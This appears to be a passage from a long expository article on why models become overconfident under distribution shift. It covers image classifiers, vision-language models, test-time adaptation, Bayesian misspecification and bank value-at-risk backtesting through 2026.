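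A second collection, ImageNet-A, contains photographs of familiar classes that the same 50-layer ResNet misclassifies. The models' average confidence on these was only 34% to 42%, which was still far too high for the epinet, since it classified fewer than 10% of them correctly. Lu and colleagues suggest that an ImageNet-A picture contains some features of its true class, which compete with the misleading ones, while in ImageNet-O a single set of misleading features may dominate. They did not test this explanation.

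### Vision-language models

Many current systems answer written questions about images instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, gave 13 such models 849 multiple-choice questions, with each image degraded in 19 ways at five severities. Average accuracy on the degraded images fell by 4 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The models' probabilities were also spread more evenly over the options, so on average the models became less certain, as the older classifiers had.

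Confidence fell only slightly, though, by about 2 points on answers that stayed right and less than 1 point on answers that stayed wrong, according to the study's measure of how well confidence matched correctness. In 12% of cases the degradation turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the same measure implies that average confidence in the new, wrong answer was at least 68%. Sui and colleagues chose questions on which degradation had changed the answers of three small models, so these failures are probably rarer in ordinary use.

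Darkening the images produced a wider gap between confidence and accuracy in Qwen2-VL, a two-billion-parameter model. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) showed the model 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each. On the darkest versions, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The confidence it stated when asked fell by 3 points, and its internal confidence, measured as the average probability of the words in its answer, fell by 6.

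The size of that collapse is doubtful. A second paper by Ferdous, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), reports 60% accuracy for the same model at the same darkness, so the figure evidently depends on details of the set-up. The second paper also reports a more encouraging result for a seven-billion-parameter version. Ferdous set a confidence threshold at which this model would answer 90% of the clean images, then kept it fixed. The model's internal confidence reached this threshold on only 39% of the darkest images, and all of those answers were right. The confidence it wrote down remained close to useless in low light, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

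That is good evidence that internal confidence can fall when it should, though it comes from only 100 photographs and one family of fairly small open models. Researchers can read the probabilities inside those models, but companies often do not expose these probabilities for their strongest systems.

Models can answer confidently even when the image they are asked about is missing. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes tests in which researchers asked models questions such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, without supplying the X-ray. They counted a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), such replies are often correct, because the question alone can reveal a good deal about the answer.

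*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes mirages to the same gap in training that leaves a classifier's scores for a teapot to chance. The training data never pair a question with a missing or mismatched image, so training doesn't determine how the model should respond to one. A model can also lose little accuracy by ignoring the image. For 46% of the questions across ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. These tests are not direct evidence about calibration, because a confident tone is not a probability.

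### Newer image classifiers

Some recent classifiers are underconfident on familiar inputs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, nearly all of it from underconfidence. On new photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

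Hekler and colleagues found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in every design, so their results don't show that the newer models recognise unfamiliar images. The newer models started out underconfident, and the shift removed some of that underconfidence. Their advantage didn't carry over to medicine. When the researchers adapted four of the designs to classify skin lesions and then degraded the images, calibration got worse as accuracy fell in all four. They attributed the newer models' resilience on ImageNet to training on vast numbers of similar images rather than to the designs themselves.

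Underconfidence on familiar images also explains how temperature scaling can worsen calibration on unfamiliar ones. For an underconfident model, the best temperature on familiar images is below 1, which raises confidence. The model then loses the underconfidence that would have partly offset its drop in accuracy on degraded images. On the most heavily degraded images, temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 0.034. In Ferdous's first study, the best temperature on clean photographs was 0.5, and applying it to the darkest photographs raised the error from 0.65 to 0.76.

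### Remedies and the shifts they miss

Temperature scaling fails under strong shift because engineers choose the temperature T from data that contain no shift. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that in a test on satellite images, one model's calibration error under heavy cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

Ensembles have the best record of staying calibrated under shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. Ensembles of just three models were better calibrated than their members under every calibration method tested. Ensembles of models adapted from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images, gave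 the best results.

Lu and colleagues, however, found that calibration on degraded ImageNet images got worse as their ensembles grew. A temperature below 1 helped the larger ensembles, which suggests that averaging had made them underconfident. Underconfidence is easier to correct than overconfidence. The more serious weakness is that an ensemble lowers its confidence only when its members disagree, so it offers no protection against a shift that misleads them all in the same way, as ImageNet-O did.

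Distance-aware models tie confidence to an input's distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that an older type of network, the radial basis function network, behaves this way. Each of its scores is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal, and with ten classes the confidence approaches 10%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a guarantee for ReLU networks too, by adding an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones far from the data. This addresses the theorem's limit, where inputs are extremely far from the training data, but a foggy photograph is much closer than that.

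For milder shifts the results are mixed. In the satellite study, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that can also become less certain away from its data) roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier found that a Gaussian process did no better on CIFAR-10 than methods that were poor under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a technique that adjusts the temperature by distance. It helped considerably on mammograms, made calibration worse in some tests on tissue slides and did little on several other tasks.

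One likely reason is that these methods usually measure distance between the features a network computes, not between the images themselves. If the network computes dog-like features for a wolf, the wolf will count as close to the training data. Distance also doesn't detect label shift. If borrowers who resemble past borrowers start to default more often, their applications are still just as close to the old data.

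A third approach is to train on outliers. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on random noise. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On house numbers, which also look nothing like the training images, it fell from 80% to 26%. But it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs of other objects.

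Roschewitz and colleagues got better results by adding photographs of textures to the data used to choose the temperature. This improved single models' calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, which were unrelated to the textures. But it often made ensembles worse, and on some tasks it worsened calibration on familiar images. Zhu and colleagues found that methods for detecting unfamiliar classes also have a drawback on familiar images. These methods lower confidence in right answers, which makes them harder to tell from wrong ones.

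None of these remedies helps with a pure concept shift, such as a borrower's job loss that leaves the application form unchanged. An ensemble, a Gaussian process and a network trained on outliers will each assign that form the same confidence as before.

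## Why a long calm period makes estimates too certain

Unlike the image classifiers in the previous section, many forecasting models keep updating their estimates after deployment as outcomes arrive. The updates usually rely on the assumption that old and new data come from the same regime, and more data improves the estimates as long as that is true. When the regime changes, the models updated through the longest calm periods are the most certain and the slowest to correct.

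### Narrower intervals, slower corrections

Suppose a model estimates the mean of a series by averaging every observation so far, and the observations have a standard deviation of 1. After n observations, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true mean) is 1/√n. The 95% interval is ±1.96/√n, or ±0.196 after 100 observations and ±0.0196 after 10,000. If the true mean is constant, both intervals are well calibrated, and the extra data justify the narrower one.

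Now let the true mean jump by 0.5. The old estimate is wrong by 5 standard errors if the calm lasted 100 observations, and by 50 if it lasted 10,000. After m new observations the average has moved, on average, by

0.5 × m / (n + m)

so it gets halfway when m equals n. That takes 100 new observations after the short calm and 10,000 after the long one.

The interval recovers even more slowly, because it keeps narrowing while the estimate is still wrong. After m new observations, the estimate is off by 0.5n/√(n + m) standard errors, and this must fall below 1.96 before the interval typically contains the new mean. That takes about 550 new observations after the short calm and about 6.5 million after the long one, so a calm 100 times as long makes this recovery nearly 12,000 times as long. Estimating the standard deviation from the data barely widens the interval, since an equal mix of observations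 from the two regimes has a standard deviation of only 1.03.

As observations accumulate, the average becomes both more certain and slower to change. After n observations, the next one moves the average by 1/(n + 1) of the difference between them, which is about 1% after 100 observations and 0.01% after 10,000. Navigation engineers call this fraction the gain, and their software computes it from the stated uncertainty of the current estimate. In a bulletin on spacecraft navigation, NASA (2015) advises engineers to keep that uncertainty accurate so that the gain is appropriate and the software can weed out unsuitable measurements. If the stated uncertainty is too small, the software gives new measurements too little weight and may reject good ones because they disagree with the estimate.

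This false certainty is about the mean and barely affects predictions of the next observation. A 95% range for the next observation narrows only from about ±1.97 after 100 observations to ±1.96 after 10,000, and it still contains 92% of observations after the jump. The false certainty matters most for decisions that depend on the mean, such as how much to invest in a share given its expected return.

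A long history is not harmful in itself, and it makes the change slightly easier to detect for an analyst who looks for it. If the analyst compares the latest 25 observations with all the earlier ones, the typical difference is 0.5, which is 2.2 standard errors with 100 earlier observations and 2.5 with 10,000. The running average hides the change because it gives every observation the same weight.

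### Forgetting and its price

The obvious remedy is to let old data go. A model can average only the latest w observations, or it can discount the past by giving each new observation a fixed weight r:

new estimate = r × observation + (1 − r) × old estimate

Banks discount past returns in the same way when they estimate volatility.

Using a window or a discounted average makes the estimate noisier. With a window of w observations, the standard error stays at 1/√w times the standard deviation of the observations, however long the calm lasts. For a discounted average that gives the newest observation a weight of r, *EWMACHART Statement*, a page of SAS software documentation, gives a long-run spread of √(r/(2 − r)) times the same standard deviation. The two are equal when r = 2/(w + 1), so a window of 100 observations is as noisy as a discounted average with an r of about 0.02.

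| Estimate | 95% range of error in a calm | New observations to move halfway | New observations to move 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 10,000 observations | ±0.0196 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Average of the latest 100 | ±0.196 | 50 | 90 |
| Discounted average, r ≈ 0.02 | ±0.196 | 35 | 115 |

The discounted average starts correcting sooner than the window but takes longer to finish, because old data never quite disappear from it.

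How much to forget depends on how often the mean changes. If it jumps by 0.5 once every T observations, the average squared error of a window of w is about

1/w + w/(12T)

Noise contributes 1/w, and the lag after each jump contributes w/(12T). The total is smallest when w = √(12T), which is about 110 for a jump every 1,000 observations and about 350 for one every 10,000. An analyst therefore needs a rough estimate of T to choose w. A calm period without jumps is a poor basis for that estimate, just as it was for setting the floor under the predicted risk.

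Discounting can also follow from an explicit assumption. Suppose the model assumes that the mean takes a small random step between observations, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The ordinary rules of probability then lead, in the long run, to the discounted average with an r of about 0.02. The model's stated 95% interval stops narrowing at about ±0.28. If the mean is in fact constant, that interval is wider than it needs to be, because the model allows for movement that isn't happening.

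### Certainty about a wrong model

The running average is a simple case of Bayesian inference, the reweighting procedure behind Laplace's rule of succession. Statisticians call the weights on the possible parameter values the prior before the data arrive and the posterior after. The procedure can only move weight among the possibilities that the model includes, so those possibilities share all the weight even if none of them is true.

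Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved where it goes. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior shrinks towards the parameter value θ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = E[ln p(X) − ln p_θ(X)]

Here p is the true distribution of the data, p_θ is the model's distribution, and the average is over p. This value of θ gives the least bad model in the family, the one with the lowest expected log loss. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) had already shown a similar concentration for much broader families.

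The value that fits the data best may never have been true. For example, if a model assumes a single mean and receives 10,000 observations with a mean of 0 followed by 10,000 with a mean of 0.5, its estimate will be near 0.25, with a 95% interval of about ±0.014.

The posterior's width can be wrong too. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model assumes that observations have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the model's 95% intervals contain the true mean only 49% of the time. More data does not help, because the stated width and the correct width shrink at the same rate. If the true standard deviation is below 1, the intervals are too wide, so a wrong model can also be underconfident.

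Comparing wrong models can produce near-certainty in one of them even when neither is better than the other. Biologists noticed that Bayesian analyses often gave evolutionary trees a probability close to 100%, even when different analyses of the same data produced conflicting trees. To explain this, Yang and Zhu (2018) used a fair coin in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* and compared two models of it, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. The models are equally wrong and start out equally probable. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so 12 more heads than tails are enough for over 99% certainty. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a gap of 32 between heads and tails is typical, which gives odds of about 430,000 to one in favour of one of the models.

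With 1,000 tosses, one of the two models gets a probability above 99% in 73% of data sets. With a million tosses, this happens in 99% of data sets. Each model gets the higher probability half the time.

If one model is closer to the truth, it eventually wins. For a fair coin, Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% model with a 42% model, which is less wrong than the 60% one. After 1,000 tosses, the 60% model still had a probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets, and this kind of error stayed more common than 1 in 100 until nearly 12,000 tosses. They write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem arises when the models err in opposite directions; if the choice is between 40% and 42%, the better model wins without the worse one first being strongly favoured.

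More data can make the choice of model worse. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted models that assume constant noise to data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured worse and more complicated models. They propose raising the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model, to a power they call the learning rate. With a power of 0.1, 10,000 observations count as 1,000, and the interval around the running average becomes about three times as wide. But the average corrects no faster after a jump, because old and new data lose weight equally.

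*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes the problem as still lacking a general solution. A reader of the post suggested bagged posteriors, which repeat the analysis on many random resamples of the data and average the results. For a coin that lands heads 516 times in 1,000, the ordinary posterior gives the model with a 60% chance of heads a probability above 99.999%, while a bagged posterior would give it about 84%. Bagging helps when the problem is chance variation in the data, but it can't correct for a missing regime because every resample of a calm period contains only data from that period.

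### The crisis missing from the data

The cost of a missing regime has a simple formula. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers a world that switches between calm and crisis. Let R₀ be a model's error rate in calm conditions, R₁ its error rate in a crisis, and π the share of crisis cases in its training data. If conditions are calm today, let p₀₁ be the chance of a crisis tomorrow. Then

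training risk = (1 − π)R₀ + πR₁

future risk = (1 − p₀₁)R₀ + p₀₁R₁

and subtracting one from the other gives

future risk − training risk = (p₀₁ − π)(R₁ − R₀)

Suppose the data contain no crisis, so π = 0, and the model is wrong 5% of the time in a calm and 45% of the time in a crisis. If p₀₁ = 0.02, expected risk tomorrow is 5.8%, which is only 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 above the 5% in the training data. The expected gap is small even though the model will be wrong 45% of the time once a crisis arrives.

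The one-day figure also leaves out how long crises last. If each day of a crisis has a 10% chance of being its last, the system is in crisis a sixth of the time over the long run, and the model's average error is about 11.7%.

When π equals p₀₁, the gap disappears and the training risk is accurate, but the model is no better in a crisis. If 2% of the training cases came from crises and the error rates stayed the same, the training risk would also be 5.8%, and the model would still fail 45% of the time in a crisis. Improving the model requires lowering R₁, which calm data cannot do. Poudel proves a version of this by considering two worlds that are identical in calm periods but behave differently in crises. No amount of calm data can distinguish them, so in at least one of them a model must incur a loss proportional to p₀₁.

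Poudel then tested the idea on 25 years of daily prices for ten equity indices. A statistical model labelled each day as calm or crisis. Poudel trained five types of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. Poudel predicted the gap by multiplying the change in the share of crisis days by a measure of how easily a classifier could distinguish the two regimes. Over 84 test windows, this prediction had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the actual gap (95% interval 0.635 to 0.801).

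That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction used the crisis share of the test period, which nobody could have known in advance. The prediction and the actual gap also both contain the change in crisis share as a factor, and the measure of how distinct the regimes were hardly varied (0.93 ± 0.02), so much of the correlation comes from that shared factor. The ten markets also share their worst crises, so there are fewer than 84 independent tests.

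When Poudel replaced the future crisis share with an estimate of p₀₁ from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.084, indistinguishable from zero. Poudel attributes this to the rarity of regime changes, which makes their timing very hard to estimate. Another likely reason is that p₀₁ is the chance of entering a crisis on a single day, while the share it replaced covers all crisis days over two years. In the example above, these are 2% and roughly 17%. The result doesn't rule out that other forecasts of the crisis share could work.

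### Models that learn from their own outputs

A model that learns from outcomes will sooner or later receive evidence against a wrong estimate. Some systems keep learning without outcomes, by treating their own predictions as a guide. In test-time adaptation, an image classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it receives after deployment. A well-known method comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. After each batch of images, it changes a small set of the network's parameters to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

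H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and fox give an entropy of 0.52, and doubling the scores cuts it to 0.11 without changing the answer. Tent therefore trains the network to be more confident, whether or not its answers are right.

For a while this works surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues reduced errors on degraded images, and Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found in *The Entropy Enigma* that the method works even when the network's first answers are wrong. When they adapted a network only to images it had initially misclassified, its accuracy on other images rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when they used all the images. At first, the method groups similar images together and keeps them close to the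 training images of the same class. After many more steps, the groups drift away from the training images and accuracy falls.

A model's confidence can keep rising as its accuracy falls. In *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, St-Aubin and Shelhamer (2026) ran Tent on two networks with long streams of degraded ImageNet photographs. At suitable learning rates, average confidence rose and fell with accuracy from batch to batch, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the larger network and 0.94 for the smaller. When they raised the learning rates until both networks collapsed, the correlations became −0.68 and −0.52, so the networks tended to be more confident when they were less accurate.

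In this case high confidence does predict failure, which was the boldest of the three claims set out earlier. But in the healthy runs high confidence meant high accuracy, so someone who can see only the confidence cannot tell the two situations apart.

An experiment on medical images shows how the collapse begins. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a network on tissue images from one hospital and applied it to images from another, of which 50.4% showed tumours. The network labelled only 15% as tumours before adaptation and none after it. The change of hospital had moved many tumour images across the network's fixed decision boundary, and adaptation then pushed them further into the "normal" group, which drew in still more images. Adaptation helped on images from a third hospital, where the initial bias was smaller. It raised the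 share labelled as tumours from 37.2% to 47.6%, close to the true 50.2%.

The simplest fix is to return the network to its original parameters at fixed intervals, as *RDumb* (2023) does, but this discards useful adaptation along with the errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that one interval is unlikely to suit every case. St-Aubin and Shelhamer's results support the objection to a single interval. With Tent, resets every 1,000 steps raised the smaller network's accuracy from 38.4% to 42.0% but lowered the larger one's from 45.1% to 43.8%.

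Other methods reset the model only when they detect signs of a problem. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) monitors the predictions for drift and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than with fixed resets. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) ignores unreliable images and resets the network if its average entropy becomes very small, so extreme confidence itself triggers the reset.

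St-Aubin and Shelhamer instead use a score that is high only when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. A collapsing network assigns almost every input to a few classes, so its score falls even as its confidence rises. For the two networks above, the score's correlation with accuracy stayed between 0.82 and 0.95 in both healthy and collapsing runs. They pair two different networks, give more weight to the one with the better score, and reset a network when its score drops. In one test, a third network's average accuracy was 4.5% when it adapted without resets, 29.1% when it adapted with them, and 29.8% when it did not adapt at all.

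Nielen and colleagues try to stop the feedback at its source by reweighting the images so that each predicted class has equal influence on the adaptation, which prevents a dominant class from growing. Across four medical data sets, this raised one network's average accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 0.8 for Tent, and adaptation did not collapse for any pair of hospitals they tested. The method depends on a good running estimate of how often the network predicts each class, and they acknowledge that this estimate can get worse when the real mix of classes shifts.

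A copy of the original network can also help identify wrong answers. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) reports that after 50 rounds of Tent on degraded photographs, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. The change in confidence since the start had an AUROC of 0.89, because confidence in the original network's answer had mostly fallen on images the network got wrong.

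### Confidence during training

A model can also become overconfident before anyone deploys it. In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, five times on Wikipedia text and measured it at regular intervals over 3,000 training steps. Confidence here means how far the model's next-word probabilities are from giving every word an equal chance.

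Between the first half of training and most of the second, this measure rose by 0.5%, and expected calibration error on Wikipedia text rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058. On news articles, which the model had not trained on, calibration error rose from 0.033 to 0.040. All five runs showed the same pattern, and calibration did not recover in the last 100 steps.

Durai recommends that developers check calibration before choosing which version of a model to release, since the last one may not be the most reliable. But the model's training loss was still falling, so an earlier version would have been better calibrated and worse at predicting text. The effect is also small, and was found in one small model on a single unfamiliar data set. Early in training, calibration error was already more than six times as high on news as on Wikipedia, so the change of text raised it far more than the extra training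 did.

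## Bank risk models: low measured risk before large losses

Many bank risk models give less weight to older data, so a long calm does not slow their response to new data. But this also reduces the influence of the last crisis, so their estimates of risk fall while markets are calm and tend to be near their lowest when the calm ends. Banks have to compare their forecasts with their losses every day, which provides an unusually good record of how much harm this does.

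### Value-at-risk

A bank's value-at-risk, or VaR, is a loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. At the usual regulatory level,

P(tomorrow's loss > VaR) = 1%

and bankers call this a 99% VaR. If a model treats returns as bell-shaped around zero with a standard deviation of σ, then VaR = 2.33σ. Many banks use historical simulation instead. They take today's positions, work out what those positions would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years, and read off the loss exceeded on 1% of those days.

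A backtesting exception is a day on which the loss exceeded the VaR forecast. The US market risk rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) requires a bank to count, each quarter, its exceptions over the preceding 250 business days. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the count now uses the day's loss on the previous evening's portfolio, excluding fees and new trades. A bank can therefore have an exception on a day when it made money overall.

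VaR also depends on what the bank owns. A bank that sells half of every position halves its VaR, though its model is no more confident about markets than before. A falling VaR indicates rising confidence only if positions have stayed roughly the same.

### Sixty quiet days

A common way to estimate volatility is to apply the discounted average from the previous section to squared returns, with r now standing for the day's return:

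σ²ₜ₊₁ = 0.94·σ²ₜ + 0.06·r²ₜ

Analysts call the 0.94 the decay factor. It makes the estimate about as noisy as a plain average over the latest 32 days.

Suppose volatility starts at 1% a day, so VaR is 2.33% of the portfolio, and then the portfolio moves by exactly 0.4% a day for 60 days. In squared percentages, the variance falls to

0.16 + (1 − 0.16) × 0.94⁶⁰ = 0.181

which is a volatility of 0.425% and a VaR of 0.99%. VaR has fallen every day, so the model is at its most confident on the last quiet evening.

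The next day the portfolio loses 3%. By the model's estimate, this is a seven-standard-deviation loss, which a bell curve would produce about once in a trillion trading days. Sixty days earlier, the same loss would have been three standard deviations, or roughly once in 740 days. After the loss, the variance estimate rises to 0.94 × 0.181 + 0.06 × 9 = 0.710, and VaR rises to 1.96%. If the portfolio kept losing 3% a day, the second and third losses would also be exceptions, and VaR would reach 3.01% only by the fourth day.

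Historical simulation reacts far more slowly. With a 750-day window, VaR is roughly the eighth-worst loss. A one-day crash raises VaR only to what used to be the seventh-worst loss, and VaR takes about eight such days to reach the size of the new losses. It also takes longer to fall afterwards, because a crash stays in the window for three years.

The low VaR was reasonable while the calm lasted, because daily moves of 0.4% justify a VaR of about 1%. The mistake was to assume that tomorrow would be like the past month. The example supports the first of the three claims set out earlier, that confidence rises during a calm period, but it doesn't show whether calm makes a large loss more likely.

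### The traffic-light test

A perfectly calibrated 99% VaR produces 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which drafts international banking rules, introduced a test that sorts banks into three zones by their number of exceptions. To set a bank's capital, regulators multiply its VaR by at least 3, and by more in zones with more exceptions. The last two columns give the chance of landing in each zone if exceptions are independent from day to day.

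| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.02% | 3.0% |

A red result is strong evidence against a model. But a model that understates risk enough to double its exceptions still has a 44% chance of a green result, so green is only weak evidence that a model is sound.

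The test also ignores timing. Four exceptions in one week count the same as four spread over a year, although the cluster suggests that the model has failed to adjust to a change. And because the test checks only for too many exceptions, a bank whose VaR is far too high will pass. According to *Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, the financial crisis showed that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail or get into distress.

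### The crisis of 2007–08

The best study of bank VaR in that crisis is *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, by the Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszen (2014). It uses the daily forecasts and trading results of five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, VaR was about twice the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days. Losses exceeded VaR on at most 0.4% of days, and never at two of the four banks with enough data.

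From June 2007, exception rates were between 2.7% and 10%. At the worst bank, average VaR roughly doubled, while the level that actual losses exceeded on 1% of days became 59 times as high. Over the whole period, however, all but one bank had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%, because VaR was too high for years and then much too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled in the average.

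The banks' average VaR rose gradually through the second half of the pre-crisis period as their trading results became more volatile, so it was not at a low just before the crisis. Some of that rise may reflect larger positions. Either way, the models were underconfident and becoming more so, the opposite of the turkey's situation. They became overconfident after the change, when average VaR climbed only slowly until late 2008 despite continuing large losses. This slow response is good evidence for the second claim, that confidence outlasts a change, but the earlier rise in VaR is evidence against a peak in confidence before the crisis.

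The banks' methods explain much of the delay. Three of the five used standard historical simulation. The windows averaged about three years, and the market data in them were on average about a month out of date. As a simple benchmark, O’Brien and Szerszen estimated VaR from each bank's past trading results with GARCH, which is related to the formula above but pulls volatility back towards a long-run level and estimates its weights from the data. The benchmark had an average exception rate of 0.9% before the crisis. During the crisis it still had too many exceptions, but they did not cluster. However, its VaR rose too much after single large losses, and the better banks' own VaR predicted the next day's volatility better.

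The same pattern had appeared in an earlier study of six large US banks, cited in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017). That study found that VaR was cautious in 1998–2000, apart from a cluster of exceptions after Russia's default in August 1998. The 2017 paper found that VaR was too high again in the post-crisis years. *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* (Tran and Tran) also found overstated VaR before and after the crisis at seven large international banks. During the crisis, some of those banks had too many exceptions, while others still had a VaR that was too high.

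### March 2020

US banks recorded 207 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, by far the most on record, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. Abboud and colleagues, using confidential bank data at the Federal Reserve, counted 57 exceptions at the nine most systemically important banks, an average of 6.3 per bank. A calibrated model would average about 0.6 exceptions per quarter.

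Market moves were larger than in 2008. On 12 March the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, rose by 24.9 points, 3.6 times the 99th-percentile daily rise of the 2008 crisis. Abboud and colleagues then tested whether better models would have handled these moves by running several simple ones on a portfolio of equal parts shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. Historical simulation had nine exceptions in the quarter. GARCH had six if it received new data every day and its weights were re-estimated at least every two weeks, but eleven with week-old data and weights fixed in 2019.

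They conclude that the cause was mainly extraordinary markets rather than material faults in the banks' models. Regulators took a similar view and disregarded exceptions from 6 to 27 March. Without such relief, capital requirements would have risen by $3.3 billion during the crash. The relief may well have been sensible policy, but the comparison shows only that the banks' models did no worse than standard alternatives. Even the best of those alternatives had about ten times too many exceptions, so the fault was common to the whole family of models.

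The GARCH weight on the latest squared shock rose from 0.29 (standard error 0.07) to 0.39 (standard error 0.11) in March. Abboud and colleagues also suggest that this rise reflects a change in the market's structure, but it could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on VaR just before the crash is indirect. *JP Morgan, Goldman lead US banks in cutting VAR-based charges* reports that the VaR-based capital charges of systemically important US banks fell by 17% in the third quarter of what appears to be 2021. That was their lowest level since the last quarter of 2019, so charges were also low just before the pandemic. Average VaR at JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs surged over the first two quarters of 2020, then fell by 30% and 25% respectively in the third, according to *Top US dealers’ trading risk indicators varied in Q3*. The timing in this episode resembles the example of the 60 quiet days,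 with VaR low before the losses and high after them.

### Exceptions from 2020 to 2026

*Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* follows about three dozen banks that report to US regulators. The table combines the paper's counts with the figures for the two worst quarters.

| Period | Exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 207 |
| Q2 2020 to Q3 2021 | 7 or fewer |
| Q4 2021 to Q1 2023 | 10 to 30 |
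| Q2 2023 to Q3 2024 | 10 or fewer |
| Q4 2024 | 15 |
| Q2 2025 | 34 |

News reports seldom compare these counts with the number expected. With 34 banks and about 62 trading days in a quarter, perfectly calibrated VaR would produce about 21 exceptions on average. The actual count would vary a lot, because banks tend to have exceptions on the same days. A count of 10 to 30 is about right, while seven or fewer means that VaR was much too high for most of the banks. The 34 exceptions in the second quarter of 2025 were only about 1.6 times the expected number, whereas 207 is about ten times.

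VaR charges apparently reached a low in the third quarter of 2021, when the models as a group were still overstating risk. Exceptions then rose for six quarters, but from far too few to roughly the right number, so the episode is weaker evidence of confidence peaking before failure than it first seems.

Goldman lost $687 million on two days in August 2024, according to Global Trading's *Goldman lost $687m on two days during August turmoil*. Its VaR averaged $158 million that quarter, more than double that of JP Morgan or Bank of America, so it had these losses despite a relatively high estimate of risk.

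The 34 exceptions in the second quarter of 2025 followed President Trump's announcement of tariffs on 2 April. *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports that European banks had exceptions that month too, including two each at BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank. JP Morgan's losses exceeded its VaR by as much as 50%, and *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* notes that the bank had reached six exceptions in nine months. These raised its multiplier to 3.5. JP Morgan's model had already been failing for two quarters before the tariffs, so they did not end a long calm for the bank. *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*, published by Global Trading, notes that the large US banks also earned record trading revenue in the second quarter.

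*Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* (Walker, 2026) reports that Goldman had three exceptions in the first quarter of 2026, and JP Morgan and Bank of America had two each. Goldman's multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in more than a decade. Three exceptions alone would have left the bank in the green zone, so earlier ones must have counted as well, probably its two from the tariff quarter. Even a bank with perfectly calibrated VaR has a 2.4% chance of reaching three exceptions in a quarter. Among 34 such banks, the chance that at least one would do so is 57% if their exceptions were independent.

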